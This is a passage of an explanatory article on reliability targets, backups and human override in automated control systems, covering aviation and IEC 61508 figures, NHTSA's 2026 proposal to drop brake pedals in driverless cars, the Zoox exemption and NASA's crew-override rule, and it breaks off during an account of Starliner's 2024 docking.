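# Reliability targets for automated control systems and the preservation of human override

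## What reliability targets, backups and overrides are

An automatic control system measures the state of a machine and acts on it without waiting for a person. Such systems steer airliners, shut down nuclear reactors, keep trains apart and hold chemical plants at a safe temperature and pressure. Most follow rules that engineers wrote, but some newer ones are learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Where a failure could kill people or cut off a service that many people rely on, a regulator or customer usually sets a numerical reliability target, such as a maximum failure rate per hour or outage per year.

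Designers also use backups and overrides to deal with failure. A backup does the main system's job, or at least makes the machine safe, when the main system cannot. An override lets an operator stop, replace or switch off the automatic system, or exceed its limits, whether or not anything has broken. Backups and overrides cost money, add parts that need maintenance and can themselves cause accidents. As automatic systems improve, designers have to decide which backups and overrides to keep, and the numerical reliability target strongly influences that decision.

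### Reliability, availability and failure on demand

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time or on a stated demand. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, adds that the figure holds only under stated environmental conditions. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, failed when the new rocket accelerated harder than the old one ever had.

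If a system fails at a constant average rate, its reliability over a time t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. If m is 1,000 hours, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failing.

Availability is the fraction of time that a system is able to perform its function:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

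A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%. That allows 8.8 hours of outage a year, while 99.999% allows about five minutes. The American public telephone network averaged better than 99.999% over two years in the 1990s, according to figures that Littlewood and colleagues cite.

A system can have high availability but low reliability. A computer that crashes every ten hours on average and restarts in 36 seconds has an availability of 99.9%, but its chance of getting through a ten-hour flight without a crash is only 37%. A 36-second outage may be tolerable in a booking system but can be fatal in a flight control system.

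A third measure, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), applies to protection systems, which act only when a plant or vehicle leaves its safe limits. A reactor's shutdown system may wait years for a real emergency, so engineers want to know the chance that it will fail when one comes. Pepperl+Fuchs, a supplier of equipment for process plants, defines pfd as the system's "non-availability" at the moment of the demand. For example, a valve that seized in March, and that nobody has tried since, is already unavailable when an emergency comes in October.

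A valve's pfd therefore depends on how often technicians test it. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate and the tests are evenly spaced, the average pfd is roughly the fault rate times half the interval between tests. A valve that develops one hidden fault per million hours has an average pfd of about 0.0044 with yearly tests and about 0.0004 with monthly tests.

### The main numerical targets

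The best-known target in this field comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for makers of large aircraft, bases the permitted probability of each failure condition on its severity.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
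| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few people seriously or fatally hurt | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The regulation's term for the bottom row is "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how this was given a numerical value of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The overall aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition may contribute one hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

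The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one catastrophic condition has roughly a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at their limit, the fleet would have about nine such accidents.

The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. It accepts a calculated result within a factor of three of the catastrophic limit, because data on component failures are seldom precise, and it wants engineering judgement alongside the calculation. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The only exceptions are very narrow, such as failures that any experienced engineer would agree could not happen.

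Outside aviation, the usual reference is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The IEC (2010) gave its second edition the status of a basic safety publication, a foundation for the standards of particular industries. Regulators take international standards of this kind as their measure of "accepted good practice", as the IEC (2022) puts it in an overview. Under IEC 61508, engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the bands:

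| Level | Rare demands: average pfd | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. By pfd, the valve in the earlier example is in the SIL 2 band if tested yearly and the SIL 3 band if tested monthly. The most demanding industrial band extends down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic conditions.

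### Why safety and availability can conflict

Some machines have a safe state, a condition in which people can leave them without danger. A stopped train is in a safe state, and so is a shut-down reactor, as long as something keeps removing the heat its fuel still produces. A protection system can respond to almost any doubt about safety by stopping such a machine, but the more readily it does so, the more service is lost.

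A voting rule that reduces missed emergencies can increase needless stops. Suppose a train has two independent sensors, each of which misses 1% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of journeys. If either sensor alone can stop the train, the system misses an emergency only when both sensors miss it, one time in 10,000, but the train stops needlessly on about 2% of journeys. If both sensors have to agree, needless stops fall to at most one journey in 10,000, but the system misses about 2% of emergencies. With a third sensor and a two-out-of-three vote, both rates are about three in 10,000. This is one reason engineers install three or four channels where two might seem enough.

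Needless stops can also cause harm. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a limit on unwanted shutdowns as well as a target for shutting down on demand, and Littlewood and colleagues class the limit as a safety matter too, though a lesser one. Good design can ease the conflict by turning dangerous failures into safe ones, which make a needless shutdown more likely but not a missed one. CANDU reactors, a Canadian type, were among the first to use programmable computers for the shutdown decision. In 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure was safe, and none caused a needless shutdown. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four was potentially unsafe. The difference was due in large part to the computers' self-checks, which caught faults early.

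An aircraft in flight has no safe state. A person or a system must keep controlling it until it lands, so a loss of availability is itself dangerous. In *Dependable Control Systems Design and Evaluation*, Alho and Mattila distinguish fail-safe systems, which can retreat to a safe state, from fail-operate systems, which must keep working despite their faults. They consider redundancy, which means having more than one independent way to do a job, mandatory for fail-operate systems but harder to justify where a machine can simply stop. At JET, an experimental fusion reactor in England, the control system for remote-handling equipment responded to severe errors by cutting all power, applying the brakes and opening the emergency stop circuit, which has no equivalent for an airliner in flight.

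Availability targets also matter when people decide whether to stop a system. With a target of 99.999%, a one-hour precautionary stop uses up more than eleven years of permitted outage.

### Kinds of backup and kinds of override

A manual backup is a set of controls that lets a person do the job when the automatic system fails, such as a steering wheel in a self-driving car. A conventional backup is an automatic fallback that uses older or simpler technology, such as fixed electrical logic without software. At Sizewell B, the automatic primary protection system runs on software, and a hard-wired secondary system serves as the conventional backup, which can shut the reactor down, also automatically, if the software fails.

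The two kinds are treated differently in a safety calculation. Engineers can estimate a pfd for a hard-wired circuit from the failure records of its parts. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so its guidance is to assess whether pilots would recognise the failure and could respond in time without excessive workload. If so, the analysis may count their action as successfully done, which in effect treats the pilot as a perfect backup. Otherwise it gives no credit for the pilot's action. The FAA allows manufacturers to use crew action to reduce the effect of a failure, but not as a substitute for sound system design.

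Overrides come in four kinds:

- An operator can stop the machine, as with an emergency stop button. This takes little skill, but it needs a safe state to stop in.
- An operator can take over and do the controller's job by hand. This needs working manual controls and a person in practice.
- An operator can exceed a limit while the controller goes on running. On some airliners, a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the computer's limits on the aircraft's attitude. On others, no amount of force will do it.
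- An operator can switch a system off, for instance by disabling a protection system that seems to be giving false alarms. For as long as it is off, its pfd is 1.

A design can permit one kind of intervention and forbid another. According to Littlewood and colleagues, operators at Sizewell B cannot override the protection system's shutdown actions for the first 30 minutes after it detects a potentially hazardous situation. They may still take steps that can only help, such as bringing in an alternative cooling system. The delay gives operators time to work out what is happening, and the automatic system has to be dependable enough to keep the plant safe without them until then.

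An override is also different from a backup, although one set of controls may serve as both. A stop button is an override because it gives an operator authority over a controller that is working normally, while the secondary shutdown system at Sizewell B is a backup that gives nobody extra authority.

### What happens when two systems can fail together

Suppose that a main protection system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and its backup has a pfd of 10⁻³. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is the product:

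10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Two fairly ordinary systems together reach one failure in 10 million demands. The FAA applies the same reasoning to a catastrophe that requires two failures, one of which may already be present but undetected. If the undetected failure is present no more than one time in 1,000 and the other occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combination meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours needs checking at least every 100 hours to stay within the one-in-1,000 limit.

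All of this depends on independence. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables several channels meant to back each other up. The sources that the FAA lists include local fires, leaking fluid, loss of a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds more than one system, and mistakes in specification or maintenance. Suppose that 1% of the main system's failures also disable the backup. The backup still fails on its own in one case in 1,000 of the remaining 99%, so the probability of losing both becomes:

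10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The probability that both systems fail is now eleven times the simple product. Making the backup ten times more reliable lowers it only from 1.1 to 1.01 in a million, and even a backup that never failed by itself would leave it at 1 in a million. Cutting the shared fraction from 1% to 0.1% instead lowers it to about 0.2 in a million. Spending money on separating the two systems can therefore improve safety more than spending it on improving either one.

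The 1% is an illustration. Real fractions are hard to measure, and the method in part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) covers only hardware causes. Software makes the difficulty worse because identical copies of a program or learned controller contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the backup differently so that one fault is less likely to defeat both systems. If nobody can show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and its rule against catastrophic single failures applies to the pair.

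### How a target changes the case for a backup

A reliability target can make a backup necessary. If a plant needs a pfd of 10⁻⁷ from its protection as a whole, but the regulator will credit the main system with no better than 10⁻⁴, the remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from another system. British nuclear practice deliberately works this way, using what Littlewood and colleagues describe as "claim limits", which cap the reliability that a safety argument may assume, whatever the designer believes. The limit was 10⁻⁵ for a system whose redundant channels are all alike, and in practice about 10⁻⁴ for one that runs on software. Designers who need better than the limit have to add a different kind of system. At Sizewell B, the requirement was 10⁻³ for the software-based system and a stricter 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired one, which used older technology.

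A backup also reduces how reliable the main system has to be. Littlewood and colleagues recommend using lines of defence outside the software to reduce what the software has to achieve. Backups help meet availability targets in a similar way. A single unit with 99.9% availability cannot meet a target of 99.999%, but two independent units, either of which can carry the load, would both be down for only about half a minute a year.

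A high claim for the main system has the opposite effect. Suppose that the plant places one demand a year on its protection. If the main system's probability of failure is 10⁻⁴ per demand, the backup prevents about one accident in 10,000 years of operation. If the owner claims 10⁻⁷ for the main system alone, the same backup, at the same price, appears to prevent only about one accident in 10 million years. British safety law requires owners to go on reducing risk until the cost is out of proportion to the gain, and the owner can now argue that the backup's cost is. The argument is sound if the 10⁻⁷ is true, but direct testing could not confirm a figure that low in any practical time. If the true figure were 10⁻⁴, an owner who acted on the argument would remove a backup that the plant needed.

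The same reasoning applies to manual controls, but there is no agreed reliability figure for the person using them. There are three positions on what to do. The first is that designers should remove manual controls once the automatic system is more reliable than the people who would replace it, and put their effort into the system's redundancy. The second is that a person on the spot should always be able to overrule the controller, because designers cannot foresee every situation. The third is that the last resort should be a simple automatic backup, separate from the main controller and easy enough to check that engineers can trust it to bring the machine to safety.

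## The case for removing manual controls

A steering wheel or brake pedal prevents an accident only if someone on board notices that the automatic system has gone wrong and does better in the few seconds left. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may be a child, drunk, asleep or facing backwards. If the automatic system drives better than almost anyone it carries, manual controls will rarely help, and a passenger who leans on one can disrupt a system that was working properly.

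Manual controls can also limit who travels. If a vehicle's safety depends on somebody taking over, at least one passenger must be fit and qualified to drive, which excludes many of the people who would gain most from a self-driving car. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, lists rides for people who cannot drive among the potential advantages of automated driving. Makers also have commercial reasons to want manual controls removed. General Motors ended work on the Origin, a vehicle without some of the usual manual controls, in 2024, and Transport Topics attributes the decision partly to uncertainty about whether regulators would accept the vehicle.

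### The American proposal on brake pedals

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 has governed the brakes of American cars and light trucks since 1995. It requires a foot pedal for the service brakes, which slow the vehicle in normal driving, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, proposed to keep these two requirements only for vehicles with manual driving controls. Under the proposal, manufacturers could leave out both brake controls in cars that only software will ever drive. A car that keeps its manual controls would still have to meet both requirements, even if software does most of the driving.

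The brake pedal requirement has been an obstacle to driverless vehicles for years. NHTSA (2019) used it as the first example in a notice on rules that stand in their way. The accelerator never posed the same problem because no federal safety standard requires one, as NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026) in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

Summaries by the law firms Sidley (*NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and Crowell & Moring (*NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) give the main proposed changes.

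| Feature | Present rule | Proposed rule for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes | Driver applies them with a foot pedal | A system on board applies them |
| Parking brake | Driver applies it by hand or foot | A system on board applies it |
| Stopping distance | Measured from the force on the pedal | Same limits, measured from the electronic brake command |
| Holding on a slope | Five minutes on a 20% grade, held by mechanical means alone | No change |
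| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |

The requirement for an on-board system rules out cars that can brake only on an outside signal, since a lost radio link could leave such a car moving with no brakes. The parking brake must hold mechanically so that, once applied, it stays on even if electrical power fails. Both rules make the vehicle less dependent on any one connection or power supply, and supporters of removing manual controls want designers to focus on reducing that dependence.

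NHTSA would also stop requiring parking brakes to work by friction, in both ordinary and driverless cars. That requirement comes from an older standard, written when a driver might have to use the parking brake to stop a car whose main brakes had failed. Under the new rule, a lock in the drivetrain would be enough. The parking brake would only have to hold a stationary car and would no longer have to serve as a manual backup for the main brakes.

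Some trade reports treated NHTSA's proposal as a final rule. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026), for example, said in early July that NHTSA had removed the mandate. NHTSA later extended the comment period from 27 July to 26 August 2026, and it does not appear to have issued a final rule by early October. Sidley points out that until a final rule takes effect, makers have to fit the controls or obtain an exemption.

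### How a spare pedal could cause accidents

NHTSA has argued that much of the equipment in its wider programme exists to help a driver and is not needed without one. It proposed to drop the gear position display in cars without manual controls for this reason. The same reasoning applies to windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors, but not fully to brake controls, because a passenger who never drives may still have a good reason to want the car to stop.

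NHTSA also argues that the brake pedal itself could be dangerous. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes the agency's proposal, which warned that a manual control "could pose as a safety risk through intentional or unintentional misuse". A passenger might step on the pedal while changing seats, or stamp on it in alarm at a safe manoeuvre. The car would then brake hard in traffic when the driving system had not planned to, and the vehicle behind might hit it.

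Whether a pedal does more good than harm depends on four quantities. It reduces crashes only if:

controller's failure rate × share of failures a passenger would catch > rate of misuse × share of misuses that cause a crash

Suppose a controller makes a crash-causing error once in 100,000 hours, and passengers with a pedal would catch one in ten of these errors. The pedal then prevents one crash per million hours. Suppose also that passengers misuse the pedal once in 10,000 hours, and one misuse in 1,000 causes a crash. The pedal then causes one crash per 10 million hours. It prevents ten times as many crashes as it causes, so it is well worth having.

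Now suppose engineers improve the controller a hundredfold, to one crash-causing error in 10 million hours. Passengers then have fewer errors to catch, so the pedal prevents only one crash per 100 million hours. It still causes one per 10 million hours, ten times as many as it prevents.

This is the best argument for removal because it does not depend on the controller being perfect. It explains why a control that was sensible on an early robotaxi might be harmful on a later one. But the figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If passengers almost never touched the pedal by mistake, or caught half of the controller's errors, a designer would keep the pedal for much longer. Someone also has to establish the controller's failure rate, which can take more miles than any fleet has time to drive.

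Jalopnik replies that a passenger whose life depends on a machine might prefer to have the pedal anyway. That preference is reasonable when nobody knows the failure rate. It does not rebut the calculation if the rate is known and low, because the pedal would then create more danger for that passenger and people in other cars than it removed.

### What a brake test does not measure

Both the old and the proposed rule measure stopping distance from the command to brake, whether a foot presses the pedal or the driving software sends a signal. The test has never covered the decision to brake, which in an ordinary car is made by a driver whom a state has tested and licensed. In a driverless car the software makes that decision, and no federal standard yet tests how well.

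NHTSA accepts this. Its proposal does not deal with "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", in words quoted by Sidley. NHTSA promises separate performance requirements for real driving in its press release for the proposal, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium run by SAE, the engineering society, to develop them. Until those requirements exist, the agency will use its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

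Supporters' argument for removal applies to a controller that is good enough to work alone, but the proposal would let makers remove the controls before there is a federal test of whether a controller is that good. On the day it published the proposal, NHTSA withdrew the plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which driverless-car companies would have reported on their operations and independent assessors would have helped judge safety. Crowell & Moring report that industry groups found the reporting too burdensome, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join.

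Supporters of removal can fairly argue that keeping a pedal would not help a regulator assess the software or make a poor driving system fit for the road. This is a good reason to regulate the driving system directly, but a weaker reason to remove the pedal before doing so, particularly if passengers might still catch a useful share of a poor system's errors.

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of American transport unions, also objects to the order. In *TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements* (2026), it asks for enforceable standards for driverless vehicles before companies deploy them, and says some services, including public transport, will always need a human operator on board. Its members' jobs are at stake in the claim about operators, just as sales are at stake for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose chief executive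 praised the proposal in Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. The request for standards first does not depend on that claim.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, already has permission to do much of what the proposal would allow. It builds an electric robotaxi with two rows of seats that face each other, a top speed of 120 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards, including FMVSS 135. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

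Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, or 5,000 in all. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 2,500 a year is the most current law permits, and that the exemption is the first of its kind for a driverless vehicle that carries passengers. An earlier, narrower exemption covered only non-commercial demonstrations. The new one lets Zoox charge fares where state and local authorities agree.

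The law required the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. In a Reuters interview reported in The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent performance requirements. He was less confident about the driving, adding that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately."

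NHTSA dealt with that doubt by attaching conditions. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as the driving system matures, and it can withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appear. This tests the case for removal cautiously, because the number of vehicles without controls can increase as evidence about how they drive accumulates.

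The brake proposal has no such arrangement. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes updating its standards. A manufacturer that needed no exemption would not have to meet an exemption's conditions or stay within its limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. Unless NHTSA puts similar conditions into its future standards, later and much larger fleets could face less federal oversight than Zoox does now.

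NHTSA has been less explicit about steering wheels than about pedals. The Zoox decision in practice approves robotaxis without steering wheels, but none of the eight standards involved is specifically about steering. They concern defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, impacts inside the cabin, glazing and crash protection. When the brake proposal came out, Transport Topics found it unclear whether regulators meant to change any rules on steering wheels. NHTSA has since announced that it intends to update several more standards, including the one on electronic stability control, whose existing tests it identified in 2019 as impossible to carry out on a car without manual controls. That update would change a test method, but would not settle whether a passenger should ever be able to steer.

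### Stopping on request

Without a brake pedal, passengers cannot brake directly, but NHTSA told Jalopnik that it expects makers to provide some way for them to direct the car to stop, and that the method would probably vary by maker. The proposal does not require this. In a footnote that Sidley quotes, NHTSA said it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should ask for a stop or how the car should respond.

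In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) advised operators of driverless fleets to let passengers interrupt a trip in what they believe is an emergency, but noted that the industry had not agreed how much control passengers should have. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes two features from that guidance. An emergency stop commands the car to make a controlled stop, after which the operator's staff may restart it. An emergency call connects the passenger to staff, who can send the car elsewhere or have it pull over. The consortium's director, Edward Straub, compared these features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, which let people halt it and ask for help without controlling it (American National Standards Institute, 2020).

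*Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019) describes one option for an emergency stop, in which the car makes a controlled stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on. The car then waits until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to continue. If the wait may be long, the car should have a way to stay still without electrical power. It could also warn passengers that traffic may be passing close by, since a frightened passenger may open a door.

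A request of this kind has an advantage over a pedal because the driving system still controls how the vehicle stops. It can brake more gently if there is a lorry behind that the passenger may not have seen, or carry on past a level crossing before stopping. The passenger can therefore end the journey while the system prevents some of the harm that a badly timed stop would cause.

The weakness of a stop button is that its signal may pass through the same software that has gone wrong. If the controller has failed to detect a flooded road, it may still respond to the button. If it has frozen or stopped responding to inputs, the button may do nothing. A pedal with its own connection to the brakes would work in both cases. A stop button can therefore override a working controller, but it can back up a failed one only if its signal reaches the brakes by a separate route. The proposal lets the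 manufacturer decide whether to provide that route.

AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing and enforcement in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to settle these details before it changes the standard. It fears that the stop control will differ between makes of car, and it asks for concrete requirements on how that control and the on-board braking system will work together. The objection is strong, because a person in an emergency has no time to look for an unfamiliar control. Drivers can use a car they don't know partly because its brake pedal is where they expect it. NHTSA could resolve most of the problem by requiring the same stop control in every make, without bringing back the pedal.

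NHTSA wants the new warning light to tell every passenger about a brake fault so that they can make an informed choice about using the vehicle. They can decline to get in before a journey, but once the car is moving, the choice means little unless they also have a dependable way to stop it.

### Remote staff and emergency crews

If a driverless car stops and cannot continue by itself, the operator's staff usually try to help it remotely. They can choose another route, direct it to the roadside or allow it to set off again. The proposed standard would also let them send braking commands, as long as the car can brake without them. AAMVA agrees that remote braking should never be the only way to brake, and wants anyone who controls a vehicle remotely to hold the appropriate driving credentials. NHTSA is still preparing its own guidance, and Holland & Knight lists remote assistance and dealings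 with emergency crews among the subjects.

Remote help depends on a working link and a free member of staff, which is a serious limit when a whole fleet stops at once. It also depends on the car being safe where it has stopped. Unlike a train on its own track, a stopped car may be blocking a junction or a fire engine. Stopping is therefore only an approximate safe state for road vehicles, and someone may need to move the car quickly.

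There is good evidence that driverless cars handle emergency scenes poorly. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The Transportation Trades Department quotes passages in which the agency had documented cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The Straits Times reported that Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke. This shows that NHTSA's pressure can get results quickly, though the recall came after the pattern had appeared on public roads.

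AAMVA concludes that crews must keep the ability to control such vehicles by hand. A brake pedal could help an officer hold a car that was creeping forward, but it could not move a stalled car. To move one, someone has to release the parking brake and steer, or call a tow truck. The proposal would remove the hand or foot control for the parking brake but still require the brake to hold without power, so a car that lost power would stay in place. Many ordinary cars already control the parking brake with an electric switch, which does not work without power either. A better remedy might be a mechanical release and a means of steering that only emergency crews can reach.

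### Driverless metros

Metro operators have used a similar remedy for decades in unattended train operation, the industry's term for running trains with no staff on board. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since the mid-1980s and Copenhagen's metro since 2002. In normal service, passengers have no brake lever or throttle to pull by mistake.

Staff can still drive the trains manually. SkyTrain cars, for instance, have a small driving console under a cover that is locked to keep passengers from using it. If the automatic control fails between stations, a trained member of staff goes to the train, unlocks the console and drives the train out of the way, normally at low speed and with the control centre's permission.

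The debate over brake pedals tends to confuse keeping controls out of passengers' reach with removing them completely. The danger of passengers interfering is a reason to put the controls under a locked cover, but not to deny them to trained staff or fire crews. Removing them completely requires other arguments, such as the cost of the equipment, the space it takes up and the work of keeping staff in practice.

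A robotaxi company could also fit a locked console, though American rules might discourage it. The old brake standard would still apply to vehicles that keep manual driving controls, so a maker that added a console for recovery might also have to fit a full set of brake controls. NHTSA could avoid this by treating recovery controls separately from controls for use on the move.

Metros are also an easier case than roads. Their trains run on their own tracks, often behind fences or platform doors, and a control centre monitors them all. If a passenger sets off an alarm in a tunnel, many operators have the train alert staff and continue to the next station, where help can reach it. A robotaxi has no equivalent of the next station, so its designers must decide for each road where stopping would be safest.

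### Steering without a shaft

Steer-by-wire cars still have a driver but no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors read the position of the steering wheel, and electric motors turn the road wheels to match. Designers can then vary how sharply the car responds at different speeds, and they no longer have to make room for a steel shaft that points at the driver's chest.

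The Infiniti Q50, which went on sale in 2013 with steer-by-wire, still had a steering shaft. A clutch kept the shaft disconnected in normal driving and connected it if the electronics failed, giving the driver ordinary mechanical steering. Tesla's Cybertruck, which reached its first customers in 2023, has no shaft and relies on duplicate motors and electronics. If a component fails, its duplicate has to take over at once, because the driver still needs to steer while looking for somewhere to stop.

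The argument for removing the backup steering clutch is much the same as the argument for removing the pedal. The clutch adds weight and cost, and after years without use it may have seized by the time a driver needs it. Whether electronics can replace it depends mostly on common-cause failures. If each of two electronic channels has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during an hour's drive, and 1% of failures disable both, the chance of losing all electronic steering in that hour is about 10⁻⁷. Adding a clutch that fails one time in 1,000, independently of the electronics, reduces the chance of losing steering altogether to about 10⁻¹⁰. To come close to that without the clutch, the designer would have to cut the share of failures that disable both channels from 1% to about 0.001%.

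The designer would also have to show that the two channels are as independent as assumed. The mechanical clutch made part of that task easier, since a software error that disables both channels cannot jam a steel shaft. Removing the clutch and shaft simplifies the car but makes the proof harder. The driver can still overrule any automatic steering function without the shaft, provided that the electronics carry the driver's command to the wheels.

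## The case for keeping human authority final

The argument that a spare brake pedal causes more crashes than it prevents depends on knowing how often the controller fails. In the earlier example, an improved controller made one crash-causing error in 10 million hours, and the pedal caused ten times as many crashes as it prevented. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers are mistaken and the true rate is still one in 100,000 hours. The expected error rate becomes:

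(0.9 × 10⁻⁷) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Passengers who catch one error in ten would then prevent about 1.1 crashes per 10 million hours, while the pedal would still cause one, so having the pedal would be slightly better than not having it. If the chance of a mistake were only 1%, the pedal would still cause five times as many crashes as it prevented.

People who want a human to have the final say believe that this kind of doubt is large whenever a system is new or complex, and that a better reliability figure does little to reduce it.

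### What a reliability figure leaves out

Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by listing the ways a system can fail and combining their probabilities. The estimate leaves out any failure that nobody thought of, so it can be far too low even if it is right about every failure on the list. A person on the spot may be able to respond to a situation that no designer foresaw, because people can work out what to do from what they see.

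A controller can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified. If engineers give a reactor's software the wrong temperature limit, every redundant channel will apply it, and none will register a fault. Someone who can see that the result is wrong needs a way to change it.

NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, and therefore requires some means of limiting the harm if it does. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a presentation on the history of these rules, explains that the agency prescribes particular safety features, although designers would often prefer a reliability target, because nobody can validate the reliability analysis.

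NASA's 1998 rules called for a better than 99% chance of returning crews safely over the life of a programme. Engineers found the conditions of a launch abort hard to quantify, and studies for a planned spaceplane suggested that 99% was probably unachievable. NASA dropped the figure in 2003 but still required ways to save the crew.

### NASA's crew-override rule

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to let its crew manually override high-level software and automation. The standard's examples are an automatic decision to abort the flight and changes of configuration or operating mode. The only exception is when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. NASA's definition covers the death or permanent disability of anyone on board, and the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either.

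The exception matters most when events are fast. A capsule steering itself away from an exploding rocket may tumble if its computer hands over control halfway through the manoeuvre. The rule does not require designers to offer a handover at that moment, even if the crew wants one.

A separate rule requires that crews be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and the direction it points. Designers may leave this out during the first part of a launch, up to about 100,000 feet, if the rocket has so little structural and thermal margin that the crew could only follow the computer's guidance and manual steering would bring no benefit. NASA's 1998 rules required manual control in every phase of flight, but later versions relaxed this for launch. The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle both let crews steer during ascent, but no crew had done so by the time the presentation was written, and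 flight rules barred Shuttle crews from trying in the first 90 seconds.

For manual control, NASA requires at a minimum that the crew be able to bypass the guidance software and give commands directly to the flight control system. A menu of options from the automatic guidance system does not qualify, since the crew might need a path that the system would never offer. The minimum version gives the crew an override but no backup, because a failure of the flight control system would disable manual flying too. An independent flight control system, which NASA considers more robust, provides both an override and a backup.

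The crew also needs displays, instruments or windows that show what the spacecraft is doing, and the spacecraft must handle well enough for a pilot to fly it accurately. NASA sets the handling standard with a scale that test pilots use to rate military aircraft.

### Starliner's docking in June 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Barry "Butch" Wilmore and Sunita Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Its service module had 28 small thrusters for manoeuvring, and several failed during the approach. Wilmore gave Berger a detailed account in *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder*.

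Wilmore took manual control about 260 metres from the station. Two thrusters had already failed. Under the flight rules the crew should then have left, but Mission Control waived the rule. A third thruster failed, then a fourth, and Starliner could no longer move forward. Wilmore could still hold it roughly in position, but it responded sluggishly.

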